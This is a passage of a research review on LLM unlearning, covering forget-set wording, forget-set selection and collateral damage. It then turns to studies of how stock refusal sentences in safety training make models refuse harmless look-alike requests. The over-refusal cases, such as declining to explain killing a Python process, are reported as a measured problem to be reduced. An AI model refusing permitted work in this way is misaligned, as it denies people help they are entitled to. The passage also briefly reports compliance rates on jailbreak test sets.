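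The published examples reword only the questions and keep the old phrasing of the answers, including "The full name of the fictitious author", even though unlearning on question-and-answer pairs normally lowers only the probability of the answers. The result fits the idea that a fixed question and a fixed answer reinforce each other, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by varying the answers too. The relearning test also kept the old question format, which the new forget set no longer resembled. Fine-tuning on data modelled on the new questions would be a harder test.

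Diversification also reduced the side effects on some subjects. Each score below averages three measures: how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Knowledge the model should keep | Original questions | Diversified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |
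| Real authors | 0.4014 | 0.4852 |
| World facts | 0.6056 | 0.6104 |

The gain is largest for the invented authors, whose questions and answers most resemble the forget set, and it almost disappears for facts about the wider world. This is the pattern to expect if the damage spreads through shared phrasing. The diversified model still performed poorly, however. On the other invented authors, its overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.10 to 0.41, but the probability it gave those answers rose only from 0.004 to 0.06.

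Part of the gain comes from needing fewer steps. The names disappeared sooner with diversified questions, and Yoon and colleagues credit this with limiting the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent moves a model further from its starting point with every step, so faster forgetting should spare some of the model's other knowledge. Comparing the two forget sets after the same number of steps, as well as at the same level of forgetting, would show how much of the improvement comes from the wording itself.

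### Keeping the form and changing the facts

The form of a forget question can serve as a shortcut only if the retain questions have a different form. A developer can therefore remove the shortcut without changing the forget questions, by adding retain questions in the same form. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with paraphrasing in a dataset called SUITE.

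SUITE covers four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, with 25 facts to forget for each. For every fact, the training data includes a direct question that names the disaster and asks for a detail, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. It also includes a reverse question that gives the detail and asks for the name. Each question comes with ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. The test adds indirect questions, which identify the disaster only through clues such as its date. A fact counts as forgotten only if no test question gets the model to reveal it.

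Two groups of retain questions test for side effects of wording. The *syntactic probes* reuse the form of a forget question with unrelated content, as in a question about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The *lexical probes* reuse a word from a forget question in another sense, as in a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest known point of the ocean floor.

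Peleg and colleagues first trained models on a narrower set, with only the direct questions to forget and questions on related topics to retain. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B answered 36 percent of the syntactic probes and 70 percent of the lexical ones. These figures fell to 6 and 42 percent after GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain set), and to 26 and 58 percent after NPO.

The RMU model lost only two points on the syntactic probes, but it produced gibberish for all ten questions Peleg and colleagues tried that contained the word "Challenger", including one about the Dodge muscle car. When they wrote "challenger" with a lowercase c, the model gave readable though often wrong answers, so it had evidently learned to react to the capitalized spelling.

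They then trained the same methods on the full SUITE data. The comparison includes JensUn, from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions and to match its original outputs on retain questions. JensUn++ is a later version that produces complete refusals. "Facts still known" is the percentage of facts that at least one test question could draw out, and the retain score is the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

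| Method | Facts still known: narrow data | Facts still known: SUITE | Retain score: narrow data | Retain score: SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

The broader data greatly improved GradDiff's retain score and NPO's forgetting, but not NPO's retain score. RMU still failed to make the model forget. After RMU training on SUITE, the model produced only 8 percent of the facts in response to direct questions but 96 percent in response to reverse ones.

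### What the extra paraphrases contributed

Paraphrases can't explain these gains, because the narrow set already had the same ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of every direct question. After NPO on the narrow set, the model could still answer 23 of the 25 reverse questions, while after NPO on SUITE it could answer none. Training on many rewordings of a direct question evidently does little to stop the model from answering the reverse question.

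GradDiff's rise from 23.8 to 45.2 isn't purely an effect of the data either, because Peleg and colleagues tuned each method separately for the two sets. For GradDiff on SUITE, they used a learning rate ten times lower than on the narrow set and gave the retain loss twice the weight of the forget loss instead of equal weight. Both changes tend to protect what the model should keep.

To find out which retain questions mattered, they removed one group at a time while keeping the total number of training samples the same. They did this only for JensUn++, which forgot every fact in every run. The retain score fell from 50.5 to 48.5 without the syntactic questions, to 49.5 without the lexical ones and to 50.0 without general knowledge. The model did slightly better on the lexical probes without lexical training questions, scoring 68 percent against 62. The differences are small, and JensUn++ had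 little room to improve because it already scored 47.1 on the narrow data. The syntactic questions look the most useful of the three, but there is no such breakdown for GradDiff, where the gain was largest, and no run removed the paraphrases.

Another ablation fits the shortcut explanation better. During training, Peleg and colleagues pair each forget question with a retain question in the same format, such as a fill-in-the-blank about the shuttle with a fill-in-the-blank about something else, so that only the content distinguishes them. Without this pairing, the share of targeted facts that the model failed to forget rose from 4 to 40 percent for GradDiff and from 12 to 28 percent for NPO. But retain scores were also slightly higher without it, by one point for GradDiff and three for NPO. Matching the format therefore mainly improved forgetting for these two methods, whereas for JensUn and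 JensUn++ it also improved retention.

### Paraphrases when the model first learns a fact

Varied wording may also help when it is used before anyone knows what the model will have to forget. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Richard Perry is the father of Reid Perry. One version of the training data stated each fact in a single sentence, and the other stated it in three paraphrases. They then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with *task vectors*. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the text to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

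As unlearning proceeds, the model loses both unwanted and wanted knowledge. Wu and colleagues plotted one against the other, each as a share of its starting level, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and a larger area means it loses the unwanted facts faster. They also calculated the area without rescaling by the starting levels, which favors models that knew more to begin with.

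They scored 24 combinations of model, dataset, unlearning method and forget text in both ways, for 48 comparisons. Learning from three paraphrases matched or beat learning from one sentence in 44 of them on wordings the models had not seen before, and in 39 on the original training sentences. The exceptions on new wordings all involve the rescaled area, where the differences were never larger than 0.10. With the exact training text, for example, the area rose from 0.60 to 0.70 for Gemma2-2B with task vectors but fell from 0.59 to 0.55 for Llama2-7B with gradient ascent. The advantage is fairly consistent but modest.

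A possible reason is that a model trained on one sentence learns the fact partly as a string of words, so unlearning the string disturbs the fact less. Models trained on paraphrases did learn the facts better. Llama2-7B gave the right answer in an unfamiliar wording an average probability of 0.68 after training on three paraphrases and 0.47 after training on one sentence.

Variety did not help much when each text mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that summarized everything about one person, again in three versions, and then tried to remove individual facts. Most of the rescaled areas for the family facts were close to 0.5, so the models lost the facts to keep and the facts to forget at similar rates. When the researchers instead built the paragraphs from separate one-fact sentences, the areas increased by 0.09 to 0.14.

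A developer can use these findings when preparing data for fine-tuning. The findings are less useful for facts that a model learned from the web during its original training, because nobody chose the wording of that text with unlearning in mind.

### More wordings or more training

Adding paraphrases to a forget set usually adds training too. With five paraphrases beside each original question, one epoch contains six times as many forget examples, so an improvement could come from the extra updates alone. Singh and colleagues come close to separating the effect of paraphrasing from that of extra training. They used 100 questions about five historical events, such as the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and trained either for 10 epochs with five paraphrases of each question or for 60 epochs with no paraphrases. If the paraphrased set also kept the original questions, both schedules covered each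 fact 60 times.

A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed to give it under any of 15 unfamiliar paraphrases, both with and without other questions in the prompt. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B originally knew 76 percent of the facts. NPO left 6 percent when trained on paraphrases and 3 percent when trained on one repeated wording, GradDiff left 2 and 0 percent, and JensUn left none either way. Only RMU did noticeably better with paraphrases, leaving 12 percent instead of 19. So for most methods, repeating one wording sixty times made the model forget the facts under unfamiliar wordings about as well as training on varied wordings did.

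A short training run on a single wording can give a misleading result. After five epochs of RMU without paraphrases, the share of facts the model seemed to retain was 43 points higher under the strict test than under a test with one question per fact. But the strict test gives the model many more chances to answer, and it also raised the original model's score by 31 points. Most of the 43-point gap may therefore reflect the test rather than the training.

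Paraphrasing the forget data didn't reliably prevent relearning either. Singh and colleagues took models trained with the five paraphrases and fine-tuned them for 600 steps on 200 general questions unrelated to the forgotten events. The share of forgotten facts that the GradDiff model got right rose from 2 to 51 percent, while the RMU model went from 12 to 14 percent and the JensUn model from 0 to 3. All three had trained on the same varied questions, so the unlearning method mattered far more here than the paraphrasing. Yoon and colleagues recovered no names after fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned for at most 47 steps, and their protection might not survive a longer run.

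Wu and colleagues also compared forget sets that had one rewording of each fact with sets that had several. Under gradient ascent, using several rewordings changed the rescaled area by between −0.01 and +0.04. With task vectors, it added between 0.02 and 0.10 for the family facts but almost nothing for TOFU. This difference between the methods makes some sense. When a copy of the model overfits one sentence, its weights change partly to fit the phrasing, and subtracting that change removes the phrasing too. With several sentences, more of the change should concern the fact they share.

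The case for rewording is strongest for a forget set like the TOFU name questions, where all the targets share one format and the model needs the same phrases for other answers. When the texts already vary, more versions mostly add training. Singh and colleagues added no paraphrases for RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, because its forget set already describes each person in several paragraphs. Extra versions can also make unlearning worse, as they did in Sondej and Yang's minimal corpus when it used more than three sentences per fact. A developer can get the variety without extra updates by training once on each of several wordings instead of repeatedly on one.

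## The case that the choice of text matters more than its phrasing

Shortening, masking and paraphrasing all start from a known set of facts, but developers often don't have one. A songwriter may ask a company to stop its model from reciting a song, or a private citizen may ask for the model to forget her, and someone must then decide which texts to unlearn. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this choice strongly affects the collateral damage. If so, rewording the texts may not make up for a badly chosen forget set.

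### From a request to a forget set

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), by Jha, Allouah and colleagues, introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark built from 4,616 Billboard chart songs and 50 books. They cut each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters and give the model the first 100 characters of each window. A window counts as *extractable* if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact 100 characters that follow. Ideally, unlearning would stop the model from reciting the works requested for removal without changing what it can recite from the others or what information it can give about any of them.

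For each model, they requested up to 50 works that it could partly recite. They searched samples of the training data behind the open Olmo 3 models for related text. One search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Another found the longest exact matches. They then trained the models to unlearn the retrieved text using SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version.

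With BM25 as the search method and a sample of pre-training data as the corpus, six models lost an average of 21.4 percent of the extractable windows requested for removal and 23.4 percent of the others. Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9 percent of the requested windows and 51.2 percent of the others. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did better, losing 43.1 percent of the requested windows and 30.8 percent of the others. Using a different search method or corpus changed the averages by less than three percentage points.

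Unlearning a song's lyrics is difficult partly because the same words appear in many documents that aren't copies of the song. In one training corpus, exact matches of at least five words cover 94 percent of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of at least 25 words cover 56 percent. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Jha and colleagues also found lines from the song in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A developer who unlearns a passage from the review also lowers the probability of anything the passage says about the sandwich.

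New songs also contain older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of its lyrics appear, in runs of at least seven words, in a corpus that predates the song. Idioms and stock phrases also produce such matches. A model may be able to continue a matching line without having seen the song, and suppressing the line may affect every other text that contains it. Jha and colleagues point out that an exact match doesn't prove that a particular document taught the model the line.

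Jha and colleagues then skipped the search and unlearned the exact passages they would test the model on. This removed 99.4 percent of the requested windows, but also 86.3 percent of the others. Accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by 6.5 points, and the average score on six general ability tests fell by 5.5. Among unrequested works, the loss was 99.5 percent for songs and 66.9 percent for books. They attribute the difference to the choruses, idioms and stock phrasing that songs share, although each request included only one or two books.

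Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned to stop reciting lyrics altogether, because the retain set was always Wikitext and no training example taught the model to keep reciting other songs. One could test this by adding other songs to the retain set, much as SUITE adds harmless questions in the same form as its forget questions.

The unlearning method also mattered more than the search. Jha and colleagues reused the same BM25 forget sets with UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its original predictions with the score of each unwanted token lowered. Across three models, SimNPO removed 10.5 percent of the requested windows, while UNDIAL removed 98.2 percent. UNDIAL also removed 83.5 percent of the unrequested windows.

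The UNDIAL runs offer some evidence that content matters. General ability fell by an average of 5.3 points with texts from one BM25 search, but rose by 0.1 points with the test lyrics themselves, even though that set was larger and removed more. The retrieved texts apparently caused the damage, but they also differed from the lyrics in style, since some came from code, reviews and forums.

### Asking a model to forget what it never learned

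People who ask for deletion can't see what a model has memorized, so they may list facts it was never trained on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Confess What You Know*. They trained a Llama-2-7B chat model on ten question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors and held back another five pairs per author. They used two forget sets, one with five of the learned pairs per author and one with those same pairs plus the five held-back ones.

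Their argument for why the unseen pairs do harm uses gradients. The gradient $g$ of the loss on a set of texts is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Gradient ascent takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the forget set, $g_F$. To a first approximation, which ignores how the gradients themselves change during the step, the loss on the retained texts changes by

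$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta \,\langle g_F, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two directions partly agree. If half the forget set is learned ($L$) and half is new to the model ($N$), $g_F$ is the average of the two gradients, so

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_L, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_N, g_{\text{retain}} \rangle$$

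The term with $g_L$ is the harm that comes with removing real memories. The term with $g_N$ is harm without any benefit, because there is no memory to remove. Kim and colleagues calculated both inner products at every step and found that the one for unseen pairs was much larger. They reason that the gradient for a memorized answer about an author mostly concerns that author, whereas an unfamiliar answer has no specific memory behind it, so its gradient overlaps broadly with everything the model should keep.

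After 60 steps on the learned pairs alone, the average probability of the retained answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658. With the unseen pairs added, it fell to 0.412. The probability of the learned answers in the forget set ended about the same in both runs, at 0.312 and 0.292. The model's replies differed less. Their overlap with the correct retained answers was 0.640 in one run and 0.609 in the other.

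Leaving facts out of the forget set also has a drawback, because forgetting some facts about a person did little to remove the rest. In the run on learned pairs alone, the forget set left out five other pairs that the model had learned about each author. The probability of these pairs fell to 0.624, barely below the figure for the retained authors.

This experiment doesn't rule out an effect of wording. The unseen pairs came from TOFU, so their answers have the same style as the retained ones. When answers are unfamiliar to the model, gradient ascent has little to suppress except general language and that shared style, so unlearning them may cause harm partly because of their wording. Rewriting the unseen pairs in another style would test this.

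### When the better-matched set does more damage

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a method for finding out what a model knows. They ask the model to list everything it remembers about a person, split the replies into single facts, and ask follow-up questions. They keep only the answers the model gives fairly consistently. GPT-4o turns the facts into short questions without adding new facts.

They compared CONFS with two other ways of building a forget set without the original training data. One used question-and-answer pairs that a language model recalled freely, and the other followed the RWKU benchmark's procedure. The table also includes the original TOFU pairs. The gradient column gives the cosine similarity between the gradient for the untaught facts and the retain gradient, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The last two columns show average probabilities after full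 runs of gradient ascent.

| Forget set | Facts not in the original pairs | Gradient similarity | Targeted answers | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 0.84 | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU procedure | 68% | 0.46 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.372 | 0.621 |
| Original TOFU pairs | 0% | – | 0.303 | 0.331 |

The comparison between free recall and CONFS supports the view that content matters more than phrasing. Both sets ask short, plain questions, such as "What is Jaime Vasquez's occupation?", but the facts in free recall were mostly wrong, and it removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage.

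However, matching the forget set to the model's knowledge was not enough to prevent damage. The original TOFU pairs contain only facts the model had learned, but they did far more damage to the retained answers than CONFS did. They lowered the probability of the targeted answers somewhat further, which could explain part of the damage, but the model's replies still overlapped more with those answers than they did with CONFS (0.542 compared with 0.374). The two sets also differ clearly in wording. The original pairs use the same style as the retained ones, while CONFS asks about one fact at a time in its own style. The original set was also larger, with 400 pairs to about 300, so the model may have received more updates.

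### Predicting damage before training

If developers could predict the damage from the texts alone, they could reject a bad forget set before using it. To test how far this is possible, *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. It unlearned each set separately with the same settings and measured the change in *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

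They measured the damage on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about different topics. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by factors of 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42 respectively. The order was the same for both models and all three unlearning methods they tried, although NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by at most 65 percent even on the forget set. After gradient ascent, the Llama models' multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget set, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics.

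Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. After they made a network forget handwritten nines, it lost the most accuracy on the digits it represented most like a nine. They also proved that, for gradient ascent in linear regression, the extra error on a retained example grows, to leading order, with the square of its inner product with the deleted example.

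For the prediction task, Su and colleagues compared the damage to a set of texts $e$ with the damage to the forget set $f$. Let $d_S$ be the logarithm of the factor by which unlearning multiplies the perplexity of a set $S$. Their measure is then

$$\rho = \frac{d_e}{d_f}$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage to $e$, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage to $e$ as to the forget set. Regression models predicted this ratio from 80 features of the texts and were tested on topics left out of training. The best regression explained between 53 and 87 percent of the variation, depending on the language model and unlearning method.

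It is less clear how well these predictions would rank candidate forget sets. For UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, but a control experiment using the same test gives 0.59 for Llama. They also report a 2.15-fold spread in damage across the 100 forget sets, but this matches the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, so it may describe the gap between layers instead.

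The strongest predictor of damage was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, where an *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Closer sets suffered more damage. The next strongest was the typical length of the forget passages, with longer passages predicting more damage. Differences between the two sets in length and in variety of vocabulary also helped predict damage. So even in a study designed around topics, the form of the texts helped predict damage, although longer passages usually contain more facts as well as more ordinary words.

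### Gaps and overlaps in WMDP

WMDP's biology forget set includes the papers used to write its test questions. Its cybersecurity set comes from keyword searches, so it matches the questions less closely. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, point out that the forget texts don't cover every concept in the test. Their method suppresses only the least predictable tokens in each forget text, so it has no tokens to select for a concept that never appears in those texts.

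Rewording a forget set can't add concepts it lacks, so a poor WMDP score may reflect those gaps rather than the set's style. Sondej and Yang avoided this problem by basing their sentences on the test questions.

The forget texts also resemble the texts that WMDP supplies for the model to retain. Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each set and found that, on average, a forget document contained 20.8 percent of the words in a retain document for biology and 27.5 percent for cybersecurity. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures were 5.5 and 12.3 percent.

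They then used these retain texts instead of Wikitext with Adaptive RMU, a version of RMU that adjusts the length of the random target vector to each forget text. At the layer they used for their main results, Zephyr-7B still answered 62.6 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7 percent before unlearning and 23.7 percent after unlearning with Wikitext. At the two layers where accuracy fell close to chance, the MMLU score dropped from 58.1 to about 30 percent.

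Dang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the overlapping text. Some of that overlap must come from common words like "the" and "of", but the two sets also share a subject and a source, so the result can't show whether the shared vocabulary or the shared subject matter interfered with the unlearning.

### Crossing content with wording

Most of these experiments vary the content and hold the style roughly constant. CleanSlate cuts every forget text into the same 200-character format, *PREUNLEARN* uses only Wikipedia, and the test with never-learned facts uses only TOFU pairs. They therefore show that content matters, without ruling out that wording matters too.

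A better test would combine each kind of content with each kind of wording. Suppose a model has learned where Mara Quill was born but has never read about her pets. The forget sets could then include texts like these:

| Content | Stock wording | Short, varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | According to the short biography on the back of the book, the author was born in Velden. | Velden was the author's birthplace. |
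| Never learned | According to the short biography on the back of the book, the author kept a grey parrot. | The author's pet was a grey parrot. |

Each set would also need a common core of other facts the model had learned, worded identically across sets. Forgetting can't be measured on facts the model never learned, so researchers would compare the runs once the model had forgotten the core equally well in each. The number of facts, the number of updates and the retain set would stay the same. A third wording, equal in length to the stock version but different every time, would separate the effect of length from that of repetition.

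Tests for damage should include retained texts that share the forget set's topic, its phrasing, both, or neither. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several unlearning methods, because the CleanSlate results varied so much between methods.

Let $D_{c,w}$ be the damage from content $c$ in wording $w$. If rewording cannot rescue a badly chosen set, then

$$\min_w D_{\text{never learned},\,w} > \max_w D_{\text{learned},\,w}$$

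If the choice of text matters more than its phrasing, never-learned facts in their least harmful wording should still do more damage than learned facts in their most harmful wording. If never-learned facts instead cause harm mainly through a shared style, rewording should reduce their damage much more than that of learned facts. Kim and colleagues already have suitable learned and never-learned pairs, so the main work left would be to rewrite them in the different styles and repeat the runs.

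## The case that fixed refusal sentences cause false refusals

Few unlearning experiments change only the wording of the examples and keep their content fixed, but a large experiment on refusal training does. Kim and Kim split each of 256 replies to harmful requests into a refusal statement and a rationale, then trained models on one part or both. Models trained on the rationales alone still refused nearly all harmful requests, and they answered far more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

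### Taking the apology out

Kim and Kim used four base models, which have learned to predict text but are not trained as assistants, so earlier refusal training could not interfere. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and three of similar size from the Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers trained each model for ten epochs on the 256 safety examples and on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers from the public Alpaca collection.

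The safety examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to write safe replies to 2,000 questions that people had composed to provoke harmful answers. Most of the replies were refusals, often opening with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model". Kim and Kim found that 222 of a sample of 256 began with a refusal and then explained it. They had a larger chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, put every reply into this format, with one short refusal followed by at least two sentences of rationale. The same model produced the other versions by deleting, moving or rewording one part.

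Two questions about blowing things up show the effect. When asked about a house, the Llama model trained on full replies and the one trained on rationales alone both refused, the latter with a warning that it was illegal and could kill people. When asked about a balloon, the model trained on full replies refused again, with an apology that it couldn't give information that might cause harm. The model trained on rationales gave instructions, describing the task as "a fun and easy activity for all ages."

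The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after each kind of training. XSTest and OKTest contain the harmless look-alikes, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plainly harmful requests.

| Content of the safety replies | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
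| Statement only | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale only | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rationale in generic terms | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rationale naming the requested act | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Deleting the statement raised compliance with the harmless requests by 20 to 25 percentage points in all four models, with the two test sets pooled. In four more models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, compliance rose by 19 to 27 points.

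Training on rationales alone reduced safety only slightly. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 0.02 to 0.06 for Llama and from 0.00 to 0.06 for Mistral, and Mistral reached 0.08 when the rationales named the requested act. When GPT-5.1 graded the rationale-only models instead of Llama-3.3-70B, compliance was 0.02 for Llama and 0.00 for Mistral, so part of the rise may come from the grading. Kim and Kim also tested four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Models trained on rationales alone complied with 13 to 20 percent of these on average, one point less in each case than models trained on both parts. Training on statements alone gave the weakest protection in three of the four models, with average compliance of 25 percent for Llama and 27 percent for Mistral.

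The statement has a similar effect without any training. Kim and Kim put a few sample exchanges into a base model's prompt and let it continue in the same style. When the sample refusals had both parts, Llama complied with 52 percent of XSTest requests and 65 percent of OKTest requests. When they deleted the statements, it complied with 81 and 84 percent.

### Why the first words matter

Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the refusal statement and $r$ the rationale. If the statement comes first, the log-probability that training raises splits into two parts:

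$$\log p(s, r \mid x) = \log p(s \mid x) + \log p(r \mid x, s)$$

The model must predict $s$ from the request alone. Since $s$ is much the same in all 256 examples, the first term mostly rewards the model for separating requests that get an apology from those that don't. The model can do this with a shortcut, such as reacting to the word "kill". Every apology in the safety examples leads into a refusal, so a model that has begun to apologize will usually go on to refuse.

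If the statement comes last, the sum becomes

$$\log p(r, s \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(s \mid x, r)$$

and the model predicts the apology only after writing out what is wrong with the request. Moving the statement should therefore help, and it did. Llama's compliance on XSTest was 0.39 with the statement at the beginning, 0.58 with it in the middle and 0.60 with it at the end. On OKTest, the figures were 0.41, 0.52 and 0.54. The other models improved too, though Gemma's pooled compliance rose only from 0.48 to 0.55. All four still did better with no statement at all.

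*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that put the explanation before the refusal. The experiment trained 15 base models, each on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 refusals, using either a standard refusal alone or a rationale followed by that refusal. With rationales written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B's compliance with the safe XSTest requests rose from 0.64 to 0.96, while its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0.00 on one test and 0.01 on another. Rationales written by the base models themselves helped less. Developers can therefore keep a clear refusal and still avoid many false refusals by putting a rationale before it.

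Unlike Kim and Kim's rationales, some of these restate the request before the model responds to it. After this training, Llama-2-7B answered a question about killing a Python process by first noting that it concerned a programming operation, then naming the command. When only half of the training refusals had a rationale, the model gave a muddled reply that advised against killing the process, then suggested restarting the computer.

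Si and colleagues compared their models with ones that had seen no rationales, so their result combines the effect of adding a rationale with the effect of putting it first. Kim and Kim's figures separate these effects. With bare statements, Llama complied with 46 percent of the harmless requests in the two test sets combined. Compliance fell to 40 percent when a rationale was added after the statement and rose to 56 percent when it was added before. Mistral and Gemma followed the same pattern with smaller differences, while Qwen improved either way but much more with the rationale first.

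Asking a model to reason at test time is only a partial substitute. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to each test question, the models trained with statements improved little or not at all. Si and colleagues had more success asking released chat models to explain the question before answering it. Llama-3-8B's compliance on XSTest, for example, rose from 0.86 to 0.94.

### Repetition without refusal, and refusal with less repetition

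A stock refusal might cause false refusals either because it refuses or because its wording never changes. To test repetition alone, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale. To test refusals with varied wording, they replaced the original statements with 15 handwritten ones in different tones, such as "That's not something I can provide guidance on". The table shows compliance with the harmless requests, pooled over XSTest and OKTest.

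| Opening before the rationale | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| One of 15 refusals | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Original refusal | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The polite opening lowered Llama's compliance to 0.44 on XSTest and 0.46 on OKTest, only slightly higher than with an apology. When asked about a cracked pipe, the Llama model trained on plain rationales explained how to seal it with epoxy putty. The model trained with the polite opening thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

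This result suggests that a phrase can cause refusals without expressing refusal. "Thank you for asking!" apparently opened only the safety replies, so it marked them as reliably as an apology would. A useful control would add the phrase to the ordinary replies as well. It would then appear even more often but would no longer indicate which requests to decline. If compliance recovered, the cause would be the phrase's link to refusal rather than repetition itself.

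Varying the refusals helped some models more than others. Llama's compliance reached 0.55 on both test sets, recovering more than half of what it had lost with the original statements. Mistral recovered a little under half and Qwen a third, but Gemma's pooled compliance did not change. Variety also weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests. Mistral's compliance rose from 0.01 to 0.10 on AdvBench and from 0.00 to 0.09 on MaliciousInstruct, which is worse than with no refusal statement. Gemma's rose from 0.01 to 0.06 on AdvBench.

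The more harmful property also differs among the four models. In Llama and Mistral, the repeated thank-you did more harm than the varied refusals, which suggests that repetition matters more than the act of refusing. The reverse was true in Gemma and Qwen.

However, comparing the original and varied refusals doesn't cleanly test the effect of varied wording. Kim and Kim told the rewriting model to keep existing refusals word for word, so the original statements already differed somewhat, for instance in what they declined to help with. The varied set's fifteen phrases, if spread evenly over 256 replies, would each appear about 17 times, so that set may contain more exact repetition than the original despite its wider range of tones. A set with 256 different refusals would be a stronger test.

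Some developers of training data already vary their refusals for this reason. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, describes drawing each refusal at random from 20 templates to avoid overfitting to a single pattern. The templates are bare statements such as "I must decline that request." Judging by Kim and Kim's results, this variety may help, but the effect will depend on the model. Replacing the templates with explanations would probably help more.

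### Short explanations and specific ones

The rationales averaged 361 characters and the statements 89, so length could explain why the rationales worked better. To check, Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, which reduced the average to 98 characters.

The short rationales kept nearly all of the benefit. Pooled compliance with the harmless requests was 0.69 for Llama, 0.72 for Mistral, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen. These figures are within four points of those for full rationales (higher in two models, lower in two) and 12 to 32 points above those for bare statements of about the same length. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at or below 0.05. The longest replies, which had both parts and averaged 457 characters, led to about as many false refusals as the shortest.

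The length of a refusal therefore matters little here, at least within this range. The model is trained to imitate the extra words in a refusal, unlike the padding in a forget text, and Kim and Kim's explanations are ordinary sentences that do no obvious harm.

Whether the explanation names the harmful act matters more. In one training example, the request was to research ways to make counterfeit money. The specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the generic one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", and both continue in the same way. Rationales that named the act raised compliance with harmless requests by 9 to 15 points over generic ones, depending on the model. Kim and Kim conclude that naming the act and its risk gives the model a more informative signal than a general objection.

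But the generic version is also more repetitive. The rewriting model had to replace every mention of the act with a phrase such as "this request" or "this kind of behavior", so many generic replies must share these words, while the specific replies vary with the requests. Naming the act may therefore help partly by removing boilerplate, as deleting the apology does. Training on generic rationales in 256 different wordings would separate the effect of variety from the effect of the extra information.

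### Adding more refusals

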